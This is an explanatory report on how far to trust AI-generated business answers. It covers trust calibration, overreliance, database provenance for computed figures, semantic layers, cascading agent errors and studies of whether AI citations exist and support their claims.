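# Trust in AI-generated business answers: tracing sources, auditing outputs and the user's duty to judge

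## What does it mean to trust an AI-generated business answer?

An AI-generated business answer is a figure, factual statement or recommendation that an AI system gives someone for use at work. A sales manager types a question in ordinary language, such as how much a region sold last quarter, and within minutes has a reply that an analyst might once have needed days to prepare. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), which announces a commercial product of this kind, lists typical questions: why sales slowed, where spending is rising, which issues threaten renewals in the largest accounts and what to fix first. The user usually cannot tell from the reply alone whether it is right, because a wrong answer is written as fluently as a right one. Researchers, software engineers and professional bodies are now asking how far to trust such answers, and on what grounds.

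### Numbers, statements and recommendations

The evidence needed to check a business answer depends on what the answer is based on. Some answers are numbers that the system computes from company data. In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) gives the example of a user asking how many open orders the customer Acme Corp has. No document contains the answer, so the system has to find the right customer in a database, select the orders that are still open and count them. Ahmed contrasts this with a question about the company's return policy, which the system answers by finding the relevant passage in a document and restating it.

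A recommendation adds a judgement to the figures and summaries it draws on. For example, a system recommending which problem a company should fix first may count the contracts that are about to expire and summarise customers' complaints. But the recommendation also depends on how to weigh a large customer who is mildly annoyed against several small ones who are about to leave. A user can check the count and the summary against the company's records, but no record shows the correct way to weigh those customers.

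All of these answers pass through a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Training gives the model fluency and general knowledge but not current company data, such as last night's order book, so developers connect it to the company's own information.

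For documents, the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them.

To produce a figure, the model writes a database query, usually in the language SQL, that specifies which tables to combine, which rows to keep and what to count or add up. The database runs the query, and the model puts the result into words. A query can return the wrong number without any error message. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI's staff use to query about 70,000 datasets, and lists several faults that can silently invalidate a result. One is the many-to-many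 join, in which a row in either table can match several rows in the other, so a total can include the same order more than once.

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model together with a program that gives it tools, which are functions that call the company's systems. The model requests a tool call, the program runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Some programs also let the model write and run code. Gruenbaum and colleagues tested agents on questions about a simulated company, such as what percentage of accounts in each size class had an open urgent support ticket, which requires matching 250 accounts with 3,000 tickets. The four strongest models answered between 22 and 25 of 27 such questions correctly when they could run code. Without code, one of them, GPT-6 Astra, answered only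 8 correctly.

For each of those 27 questions, the question itself or a company document stated every rule the answer needed, which isn't true of many real questions. Gruenbaum and colleagues therefore wrote eight harder ones. In one case, the sales system listed timing as the reason a customer had dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the customer blamed an outage of the company's service. An agent that checks only the sales system gives a wrong answer that matches the record. The best agent answered the harder questions correctly in 18 of 24 attempts.

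### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers were studying how people use capable but fallible machines before language models existed. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, draws on aviation, shipping and process control. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which for a business answer means accepting the output or acting on it. Trustworthiness is the system's real capability at the task.

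Trust in a system and reliance on it can diverge. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An accountant who doubts an AI-generated figure may still paste it into a report because the deadline is ten minutes away. A colleague who trusts the system may ignore it because looking the number up is quicker. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See cite experiments in which operators with high confidence in themselves and low trust in the machine tended to work by hand. A staff survey that finds high trust therefore does not show whether people rely on the system, much less whether they rely on it in the right cases.

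Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's real capability. Overtrust, when trust exceeds capability, leads to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, when trust falls short of capability, leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined the controllers' benefits.

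Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for individual answers. Lee and See also ask whether a person's trust closely follows differences in capability, and whether it is specific to particular functions and occasions. An agent might count open orders almost flawlessly but be poor at working out why customers leave. A manager who places the same moderate trust in both answers trusts the order count too little and the explanation for customers leaving too much.

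### One hundred answers

Appropriate reliance means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, describes the two ways to fail. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. One user accepts them all. Another accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones.

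| Outcome | Accepts everything | Accepts selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 15 |
| Appropriate decisions in total | 80 | 87 |
| Wrong answers as a share of those accepted | 20% | 6.5% |

The user who accepts everything makes 80 good decisions without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance because the user is merely complying with the system. If the system's accuracy dropped to 60 in 100, this user would make only 60 good decisions, while the selective user, at the same rates of acceptance and rejection, would still make 84.

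More trust would make the selective user worse off. Suppose the company redesigns the screen to make answers look more authoritative but doesn't change the system itself. If the selective user then accepts every answer, they accept eight more right ones and fifteen more wrong ones. Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Blanket suspicion doesn't help either. A user who rejects half of the answers at random accepts 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so one in five accepted answers is still wrong.

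If the selective user's rates stay fixed, accepting everything yields more good decisions once the system is right more than about 88% of the time, because the user then rejects more right answers than wrong ones. This count gives equal weight to an hour of needless rechecking and a false figure in the published accounts, so it does not settle what a company should do, but it does show that being selective is worthwhile only if the user is good at it. Real users are often worse at it than the one in the table. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. Those who saw only its overall verdict on the price followed 70% of the right advice and overrode 42% of the wrong advice. Those who also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications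 followed 75% and overrode 36%. The two groups made good decisions in 63% and 65% of cases respectively, compared with the 75% either would have achieved by accepting everything.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it independently, even when other information casts doubt on it. The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) now lists it among the biases that can impair professional judgement, as Buttery (2026) explains in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, from the International Federation of Accountants, applies the idea to a financial controller whose company uses an AI system. The controller might see an AI-generated revenue figure that is higher than the ledger's and assume that the ledger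 is out of date. The controller might also overlook a missing liability because the system raised no alert.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, credit the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They link underreliance to people overestimating their own abilities, systems that are hard to interpret, and memories of past errors. A finance team that redoes every calculation by hand because the system once produced a bad forecast loses working hours to its aversion.

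Both terms describe dispositions, whereas overreliance and underreliance are behaviors. The behavior does not prove the disposition. For example, a careful user may accept a wrong answer because nothing available to them would have revealed the error.

### Tracing, auditing and explaining

To tell right answers from wrong ones, a user needs information besides the answer. Another question from Gruenbaum and colleagues' simulated company shows what that information might be. The question is how much service credit, a discount for poor service, the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The credit field in the contract record holds zero. Suppose an agent answers "nothing".

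An output is traceable if the user can follow it back to the data or documents behind it. In this case, the user would open a link to the contract record and see the zero. Wording that only sounds well sourced gives the user nothing to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 chatbot replies that contained something checkable and that a user had responded to. They found that 31.9% of the replies invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority and 1.33% contained a written web address, though the exported records may have lost some of the links that users saw on screen.

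An output is auditable if someone else can later reconstruct and test how the system produced it. A link that served the user well may be useless to an auditor. If a clerk corrects the contract field the following month, the link opens on the new value, and only a stored copy of the question, the query and its result can show why the agent answered as it did. Ahmed adds that a wrong answer may come from a misread question, the wrong customer, the wrong table, a faulty query or a misleading summary, and that nobody can find out which without a record of the intermediate steps.

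An explanation consists of the reasons the system gives for its output, for instance that the contract provides for no credit. The model generates this text too, and it may not reflect how the system arrived at the answer. Biswas and Lin point out that even the "reasoning" text some chatbots display does not reveal the model's internal computation. An answer can have a persuasive explanation or a complete trail of sources without having the other.

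In the Dovewood case, the link, the stored run and the stated reason could all be in order and the answer of zero credit would still be wrong. On a recorded call, the salesperson had promised the customer five percentage points of credit for every month in which it had to open an urgent support ticket, up to a limit of fifteen. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four different months, so the company owed the maximum 15%. A more thorough agent might have found the call, as might a user who knew that the company's salespeople make promises by phone.

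### Two claims to test

Many developers of these systems assume that tracing earns trust. Xu and colleagues' agent lists its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the query results, so that users can inspect the raw data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* presents such features as a way "to build trust". This can mean that people who can trace an answer will trust it more, or that a traceable answer deserves more trust because users can find its errors. The first claim could be true and the second false if users were reassured by the presence of a link but never opened it.

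The other claim is that users must keep judging the output themselves rather than defer to the system's explanation. Accountants already have this duty. As Buttery describes the code, they must assess whether a tool is fit for its purpose, understand its limitations and decide how far to rely on its output, and they cannot delegate professional responsibility to a machine. Whether carrying out that duty leads to better decisions is an empirical question, and the used-car experiment gives reason not to assume that it does. The two claims may also conflict, since users who trust an answer more because they can see its sources may check it less.

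## How can a number be traced to the data it was computed from?

A manager asks an AI system for the revenue of the North region. The company's order table has four rows:

| Order | Region | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | North | completed | 120,000 |
| n₂ | North | completed | 80,000 |
| n₃ | North | cancelled | 50,000 |
| s₁ | South | completed | 90,000 |

The company counts only completed orders as revenue, so North's revenue is 200,000. A system without this rule adds up all three North orders and returns 250,000.

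### From question to answer

The system first has to work out what to calculate. It chooses a measure, such as the sum of the amount column. It chooses a table, since a company may keep orders, invoices and payments separately, and it chooses filters, such as the region and the dates. The manager mentioned the region but not the status of the orders, so the naive system filters only by region. It writes these choices as a query:

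`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'North'`

The query returns 250,000, and the model outputs "Revenue in the North region was 250,000." The correct query has one more condition, `AND status = 'completed'`.

Some of these steps are easy to check. Anyone can compare the sentence with the query's result, and running the query again on the same data gives the same number. The choice of measure, table and filters is harder to check because the sentence doesn't include it. A user has to read the query or look at the rows that went into the total.

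### Where-provenance, why-provenance and polynomials

Database researchers use the word provenance for the record of which inputs and operations produced a result. The simplest kind, where-provenance, identifies the cell from which the database copied a value. *Language-integrated Provenance* (Fehrenbach and Cheney, 2016) gives the example of a tourism database and a query that lists the phone numbers of agencies offering boat tours. Each number in the result comes with a label such as (Agencies, phone, 1), which gives the table, column and row. Someone who finds a wrong number knows which cell to correct.

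The total of 250,000 has no such cell, because that number appears nowhere in the order table. Cheney, Acar and Ahmed (2008) show in *Provenance Traces* that a value has where-provenance only if an unbroken chain of copying steps connects it to an input. Addition breaks the chain, so every sum gets a mark that means "no provenance". Even South's total of 90,000 gets this mark, although South has only one order, for that same amount. Where-provenance is therefore of little use for most of the figures that managers ask for, which are totals, counts, averages or ratios.

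Why-provenance is a set of input rows that is enough to produce the result. Under Fehrenbach and Cheney's test, a set is enough if running the query on those rows alone still gives the result. The whole database always passes this test, so researchers have proposed several definitions that differ in how small the set must be. Fehrenbach and Cheney use a version called lineage, which keeps every row that the query used to produce the result. The lineage of the naive answer is n₁, n₂ and n₃. Lineage does not record how the query combined the rows, so the sum of these three orders (250,000), their count (3) and their maximum (120,000) all have the same lineage.

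Provenance polynomials also record how the query combined the rows. Each row has a symbol, called a token, and the database combines the tokens as it runs the query. Multiplication means the query used the rows together, so matching order n₁ with customer record c₁ produces n₁ · c₁. Addition means any one of the rows would have been enough. For example, if a user asks which regions have orders and North has three, North appears in the list with the provenance n₁ + n₂ + n₃. Setting a token to zero has the same effect as deleting its row, so North stays on the list until all three tokens are zero.

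Totals need an extension of this method, because deleting an order changes the total without removing North from the result. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, first considered listing every total that could result from deleting some of the rows. Three orders allow seven different totals, but 40 orders can allow more than a trillion. They therefore attached the tokens to the amounts inside the sum:

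n₁ ⊗ 120,000 + n₂ ⊗ 80,000 + n₃ ⊗ 50,000

The symbol ⊗ pairs an amount with the provenance of its row, and the expression grows by only one term per order. Replacing every token with 1 gives 250,000. Replacing n₃ with 0 gives 200,000, the correct revenue, without rerunning the query. Double counting is also visible in the expression. If a faulty join matched the first order with two customer records, c₁ and c₂, the expression would contain both (n₁ · c₁) ⊗ 120,000 and (n₁ · c₂) ⊗ 120,000, and the total would rise to 370,000.

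The method extends to questions that filter on a total. Suppose the manager asks which regions had revenue above 220,000. The naive query returns North, but only because of the cancelled order. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the comparison itself as part of North's provenance:

[n₁ ⊗ 120,000 + n₂ ⊗ 80,000 + n₃ ⊗ 50,000 > 220,000]

With n₃ set to 0, the comparison is false and North drops out of the answer.

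Software has been slow to implement this theory. Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025), in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, reviewed the existing tools. Two, Perm and GProM, can list the rows behind a total but cannot represent how the total was formed. A third, ProvSQL, produces polynomials but works only with the PostgreSQL database and cannot process queries nested inside other queries. Pintor and colleagues' program, DataProv, works with several databases and rewrites an ordinary query so that the result comes with its polynomial. A more recent paper, *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026), presents a working implementation for filters on totals. It also points out that, for most kinds of provenance, two queries written differently can return the same number with different records of how it was computed.

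Tracking also takes computing time. In Fehrenbach and Cheney's experiments, queries took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long with where-provenance and 1.25 to 7.55 times as long with lineage. A manager waiting for one figure might accept that delay. The more serious problem is that the expression for a real company's revenue may have a million terms, one for each order, which is too many for anyone to read.

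### What a list of rows can and cannot show

A company can get a basic row-level trace without special database software. *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes CycleSQL, a program that removes the sum or count from an AI-generated query and runs the rest to retrieve the underlying rows. For the naive North query, this returns the three North orders.

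If the list includes the status column, the user sees "cancelled" beside the third order. A finance manager who knows the company's rule will spot the mistake at once. A new employee may see nothing wrong, since all three orders belong to North, their amounts are correct, and they add up to 250,000. The trace is accurate, but the query used the wrong definition of revenue, and the rows do not contain the right one.

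The list might not include the status column. To keep its output short, CycleSQL retrieves only the columns that the original query used and those that identify each row. The naive query is wrong because it ignores the status column, so CycleSQL's list would contain the order numbers, regions and amounts but omit the one column that exposes the error. A trace meant for checking should show whole rows, or at least the columns that the company's definitions mention.

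A list of rows also cannot show what is missing from it. If a clerk had entered a fourth North order under "Nth", the filter would exclude it from both the total and the trace. Pintor and colleagues mention a separate technique, why-not provenance, which explains why a row is absent from a result, but a user has to suspect that something is missing before using it.

Sometimes a query selects the right rows but performs the wrong operation on them. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a user asks for the flight numbers of all flights on an Airbus A340-300, and the system answers "2". The query found the right flights, 7 and 13, but counted them instead of listing them. Translating the query back into English did not expose the error, because the translation still seemed to match the question. CycleSQL therefore describes the rows and the operation together ("there are 2 flights in total"),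 and another model checks this description against the question. If they do not match, CycleSQL tries a different query.

This check raised the accuracy of one query-writing model by 2.6 percentage points, to 82.0%, on Spider, a standard set of test questions. It would not help with North's revenue, because "the three North orders total 250,000" is a reasonable answer to the manager's question as worded. The system needs the company's definition of revenue.

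### Writing the definitions down

A semantic layer is a written or coded definition of a company's measures. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) gives an example in which revenue is the sales amount from online sales, excluding cancelled orders, which is close to the rule that the North query needs. A semantic layer also specifies which sales table to use for each question, how to calculate measures such as the return rate, and whether "region" refers to the customer or the store. It records oddities in the data too, such as a promotion code that means "no discount".

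A semantic layer can be a document given to the model along with the question. The model may then apply the definitions, but nothing ensures that it does. A semantic layer can also be code. The model then outputs a request for "revenue" in "North", and a program turns the request into a query that always includes the condition on completed orders. If the request names an undefined measure, the program returns an error.

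Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the document form. They wrote 100 questions about a retail database with 25 tables and dropped one because its reference query needed too much memory. Three models answered each question twice, once with only a description of the tables and columns and once with a document of about 9,000 characters written by an analyst. Each time, the model had one attempt and could not run its query or correct it.

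| Model | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The improvement was much larger than the differences between the models. Without the document, the models often added up daily stock counts as if each day's stock were new, which gave totals about a thousand times too high. They also calculated "last quarter" from today's date, although the data ended in 2009, and got empty results. A user would notice an empty result, but would notice the inflated stock total only if they knew roughly how much stock the company holds.

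Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, so they have a commercial interest in this result. The test covered only one database, and one of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the grader. The analyst who wrote the document had seen the data but not the final questions.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite BIRD, an academic set of test questions, on which one sentence of background information per question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55%. The same information raised human experts' accuracy from 72% to 93%, which suggests that skilled people also get numbers wrong when nobody has told them what the columns mean.

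Even with the definitions, the models got almost a third of the questions wrong. Many of these involved percentiles, correlations or rankings that the document did not define, and some were ambiguous. It is unclear how much the result applies to agents that can explore the data and try again. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent that had to look up equivalent definitions did no better than models given no definitions, but give few details.

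### Silent semantic errors

A query makes a silent semantic error when it runs without fault but returns a result with the wrong business meaning, as the naive North query does. *AgentOnto*, a paper by Pan, Zuo and colleagues for a 2027 conference, measured how often such errors occur and tested whether enforcing the definitions prevents them.

Their system, AgentOnto, uses an ontology, here a structured description of a company's concepts, the formulas for its measures and where the data are in the database. Given a question, AgentOnto first writes a plan that refers to entries in the ontology. It may also ask the user for clarification or report that the data cannot answer the question. Otherwise, it checks the plan against the definitions and turns it into a database query only if it passes. For North's revenue, the plan would refer to the company's definition of revenue, and the query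 would exclude the cancelled order.

Pan and colleagues tested AgentOnto on 606 requests about economic development and air quality. About a quarter were too vague or asked for something the data could not support, so the right response was to give no number. They also gave the same model, gpt-5.6-terra, various kinds of background information and let it write queries directly. The table shows averages for the two subjects.

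| How the system worked | Requests answered with a result | Results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model saw only the database's structure | 76.8% | 80.1% |
| Model saw business documents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Model saw the ontology | 81.5% | 50.9% |
| AgentOnto enforced the ontology | 75.7% | 5.5% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the model had the same definitions in both. When it could only read them, half of its results were wrong. Four earlier methods for writing queries or operating databases, running on the same model, had error rates between 44.0% and 56.5%. They returned a result for at least 92% of requests, so some of their errors came from answering when they should have asked for clarification or declined.

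Pan and colleagues designed both AgentOnto and the test, and AgentOnto might do less well on another company's questions. The 5.5% also depends on having a good ontology. AgentOnto handled 95.9% of requests correctly with the fixed ontology used in this comparison, but 87.5% when it had to build and refine its own from the database, documents and examples. In a trial at a consumer manufacturer, it passed 20 of 24 tasks. The other four failed because the ontology lacked a rule for calculating total share across price segments, and AgentOnto passed all 24 once the rule was added.

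Enforcement also repeats any error in a definition. If someone had coded North's revenue to include cancelled orders, every user would get 250,000 every time, and comparing two reports would not reveal the error. Someone still has to check the definition itself, but one check covers every answer that uses it.

### Errors that spread from one answer to the next

Managers usually ask follow-up questions. If the next one is what share of the company's revenue came from North, a system that reuses the 250,000 will answer 73.5%, when the correct share is 69.0%. The second calculation is sound, so the error comes from the reused figure, and a trace that stops at the first answer will not show what caused it.

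Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AvalancheBench*, measured how often this happens. Most of them work at Snowflake, a database company whose products they used in the test. They invented a clothing brand, a travel agency and a software company, and generated reviews, pictures, documents and sales records for them. They knew the right answers because they had set the underlying facts. Agents received a set of related questions about each company, 58 in all, and had to write a report. The best combination of model and software, which used GPT 5.6 Sol, earned 82% of the available points on average.

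Answers that reused a wrong result from another question accounted for about 29% of the points agents lost. Including the original mistakes, the share was 42.2%. Each original mistake led to errors in about two further answers. In one run, an agent sorted the travel agency's advertising pictures by subject using labels it had made up after looking at a single picture. It missed at least two of the six subjects, and four later answers about audiences, budgets and creative strategy failed for the same reason.

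Misread requirements were the largest source of error, at 51.5% of lost points. For one question, an agent had to compare sales in the months when a product defect was at its worst with sales in the same months a year later. It correctly identified those months as June through September but used April through September in the comparison. Every number in such an answer can come from real sales records, so tracing the numbers won't reveal the error unless the reader also checks the dates against the question.

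Kłeczek and colleagues recommend that agents track provenance and recalculate any answer that depends on a result they later find to be wrong. Provenance polynomials suit this purpose. If the share calculation keeps the tokens for the individual orders, setting n₃ to zero corrects both North's revenue and its share. The scores Kłeczek and colleagues report are somewhat uncertain, because the three language models that graded the answers all agreed on only 67% of them. The researchers have not yet compared these grades with human ones.

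Gruenbaum and colleagues' tests on a simulated company showed that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do better when they have the rules they need. Even the best agent's mistakes on the harder questions suggest that finding the relevant facts is now a bigger obstacle than writing the query. A better model can search more thoroughly, but it cannot find a rule that an accountant knows but nobody has written down.

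### Can people find the errors?

Someone who knows the definition still has to notice when the query departs from it. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) studied 20 professionals and graduate students who could already write SQL. Ten used a commercial system, built on the older model GPT-4o, that wrote queries they could read and edit. The other ten wrote their own. Both groups were given the same 12 questions, with hints about which columns and conditions to use.

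The people with AI help took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Without one person in the AI group whose system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, the difference shrinks to 50% against 64%. Because the AI group worked faster, the two groups produced similar numbers of correct answers per hour, 4.6 and 4.2.

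More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned something plausible. One question was how many authors in a database were named Adam. Four of the ten people with AI help submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It returned 39 instead of the correct 21 because it also counted people such as Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. Glancing at the 39 names would have revealed the mistake. Row-level traces work best for errors like this, where an ordinary reader can see that a row does not belong.

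Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 people thinking aloud as they worked. Of the tasks on which someone expressed satisfaction, 10 of 23 ended in a wrong answer among people with AI help, and 26 of 75 among people writing their own queries. Confusion was a better guide, since people in both groups were less likely to solve the tasks on which they expressed it. Only four of the 11 had AI help, which is too few to tell whether AI makes this problem better or worse.

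A better display may help people check answers. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study of SQLucid, a tool that explains a query in plain language, highlights which parts of the question match which parts of the query, and lets the user edit the result directly. The 30 participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% with a tool that showed intermediate results on a small sample of data and 56% with one that asked them to confirm its choices. SQLucid also narrowed the gap between novices and experts, and its users were the most confident.

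Ipeirotis and Zheng also discuss a less encouraging study by Ning and colleagues, in which step-by-step explanations, diagrams and dialogues made people neither faster nor more accurate than simply editing the query did. Ning and colleagues attributed this mainly to the difficulty of the errors in their test, and noted that the tools did little to help people check their own corrections. A display that helps with simple mistakes may therefore help less with the subtle ones that remain as models improve.

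Unlike many business users, Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants could read SQL and had hints that explained the terms in each question. A manager asking for North's revenue may not be able to read the query or think to ask about cancelled orders. A short note beside the figure, giving the total for each order status, would let the manager see that 50,000 of the 250,000 came from a cancelled order without reading the query or a long list of rows.

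## Does a citation show that the source supports the answer?

Many business answers, such as summaries of a contract or a market, are written in sentences and come with citations instead of a list of rows. A citation is weaker evidence than a row-level trace. A database produces the trace by running the query, whereas a language model usually writes citations as it writes other text, by adding one likely piece after another. This process does not guarantee that the source exists or contains the claim. Audits from 2026 found that most cited sources exist but many do not support the claims they accompany.

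### How a system attaches citations

Most systems cite passages that the model received before it wrote the answer, as in retrieval-augmented generation. The software numbers the passages, instructs the model to put a passage's number after each statement that comes from it, and then turns the numbers into links. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the four steps used by Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite passages this way. The model predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which of them to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with citations.

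In other systems, the model first writes its answer, with or without retrieved passages, and a separate search then finds sources that match each statement. Wallat and colleagues point out that such a citation cannot reflect how the model produced the answer, because the search happens after the answer is written. The citation can still be useful, just as a lawyer can properly cite a statute she looked up only to confirm what she already knew.

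Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, have more steps between the source and the answer. In the usual arrangement, as Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, one component searches the web and condenses the pages, another turns the results into notes with citations, and a coordinating component, the orchestrator, assembles the notes into a report. The orchestrator may write a sentence about a page whose text it never received. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which both the message and the record of where it came from can change along the way.

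### One answer, four tests

Suppose a manager asks whether the company can leave its contract with a haulage firm, Harlow Freight, before the contract ends. The system's answer makes four claims:

| Claim | Cited document | Does the document support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The contract runs until 31 March 2028 | Contract | Yes |
| | Renewal letter | Yes |
| Either side can end it with 90 days' notice | Contract | Yes |
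| | Purchasing policy | No, it doesn't mention Harlow |
| Ending it early costs 5% of the annual fees | Amendment | No, the fee in the amendment is 15% |
| Harlow missed its delivery target in three of the last four quarters | None | |

A citation can fail in several ways, and each needs its own test. The easiest test is to check whether the source exists. This answer passes that test because all four cited documents are in the company's files.

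The next test is citation support, which is whether the source backs the claim. The amendment exists and concerns the right contract and the right fee, but the figure in it is three times as high as the one in the answer. A manager who only glanced at the title would not notice.

A citation's faithfulness depends on whether the model used the source to produce the claim. The table cannot show this. Ninety days is a common notice period, so the model might have written "90 days" without using the contract and then added the contract as a plausible source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model can meet the second condition but not the first if it uses a source and misreads it, which may be how 15% became 5%.

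The last test is whether the answer left out anything important. Suppose the files also contain a side letter in which Harlow agrees to waive the fee if it misses its delivery target twice in a year. The company may then owe nothing. Checking every citation would not reveal this, because none leads to the side letter.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Three of the five citations in the Harlow answer support their claims, so its precision is 60%. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. Only two of the answer's four claims, the end date and the notice period, are fully supported, so its recall is 50%. Auditors usually leave sentences that need no source, such as "Here is what the contract allows," out of the count.

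Either precision or recall can mislead on its own. If the system deleted the citations to the purchasing policy and the amendment, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% and the answer would still give the wrong fee. If the system instead cited every document in the files for every claim, recall would rise because the claim about deliveries would be covered, but most of the citations would be useless.

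Some researchers define precision and recall differently. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, compares the sources a system cites with a reference list of the sources it should have cited. Precision is then the share of cited sources that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the system cited. Suppose an experienced contract manager would have used five documents for the Harlow question: the contract, the renewal letter, the amendment, the delivery records and the side letter. The system cited four documents, three of them on this list, so its precision is 3/4, or 75%, and its recall is 3/5, or 60%. These definitions count the amendment as a correct citation even though the answer misreports it.

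Neither pair of numbers measures whether a claim is true. If Harlow and the company had agreed on a new notice period last month, the old contract would still support the claim of 90 days, but the claim would be wrong.

### Do the cited sources exist?

Invented references, once very common, have already caused trouble for lawyers and consultancies. A 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the scholarly references produced by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those produced by GPT-4 did not exist. Those models wrote references without searching for them.

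Web search has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents gave in answers to research questions on finance, science and technology. A program tried to open each link and, if it was dead, searched for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed, so Rao and colleagues counted a dead link as invented only if it had no archived copy.

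By this count, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. The two research agents together invented 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search, but the difference was mostly due to Google's agent. That agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, though they could not inspect either system. The count is approximate because the archive does not hold every page that has existed. The systems are also old by now, since the ten include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

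A second test covered 168,021 links in AI answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 8.2% of the links were dead. Business had the lowest rate, 5.4%, and theology the highest, 11.4%.

This kind of error is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the models a small program that checks whether a link works, and let them correct their answers before submitting. The share of links that the program classified as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the sites block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A much weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept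 proposing links that had already failed it.

In biomedical research, invented references are rarer still. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had three models answer open research questions using ten scientific databases. About 35 of their 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, had identifiers that matched no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the checking program had treated temporary refusals from the databases as missing records. A company that automates this check could make the same mistake and reject good citations.

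Citations to nonexistent documents should hardly be a problem when the sources are a company's own files, because the software has a complete list of them and can reject any citation that isn't on it.

### Does the source support the claim?

Jeong next tested whether the real sources supported the claims. One model wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an article by its number in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text, but the PubMed number belonged to a real article about eye disease that did not mention a vaccine.

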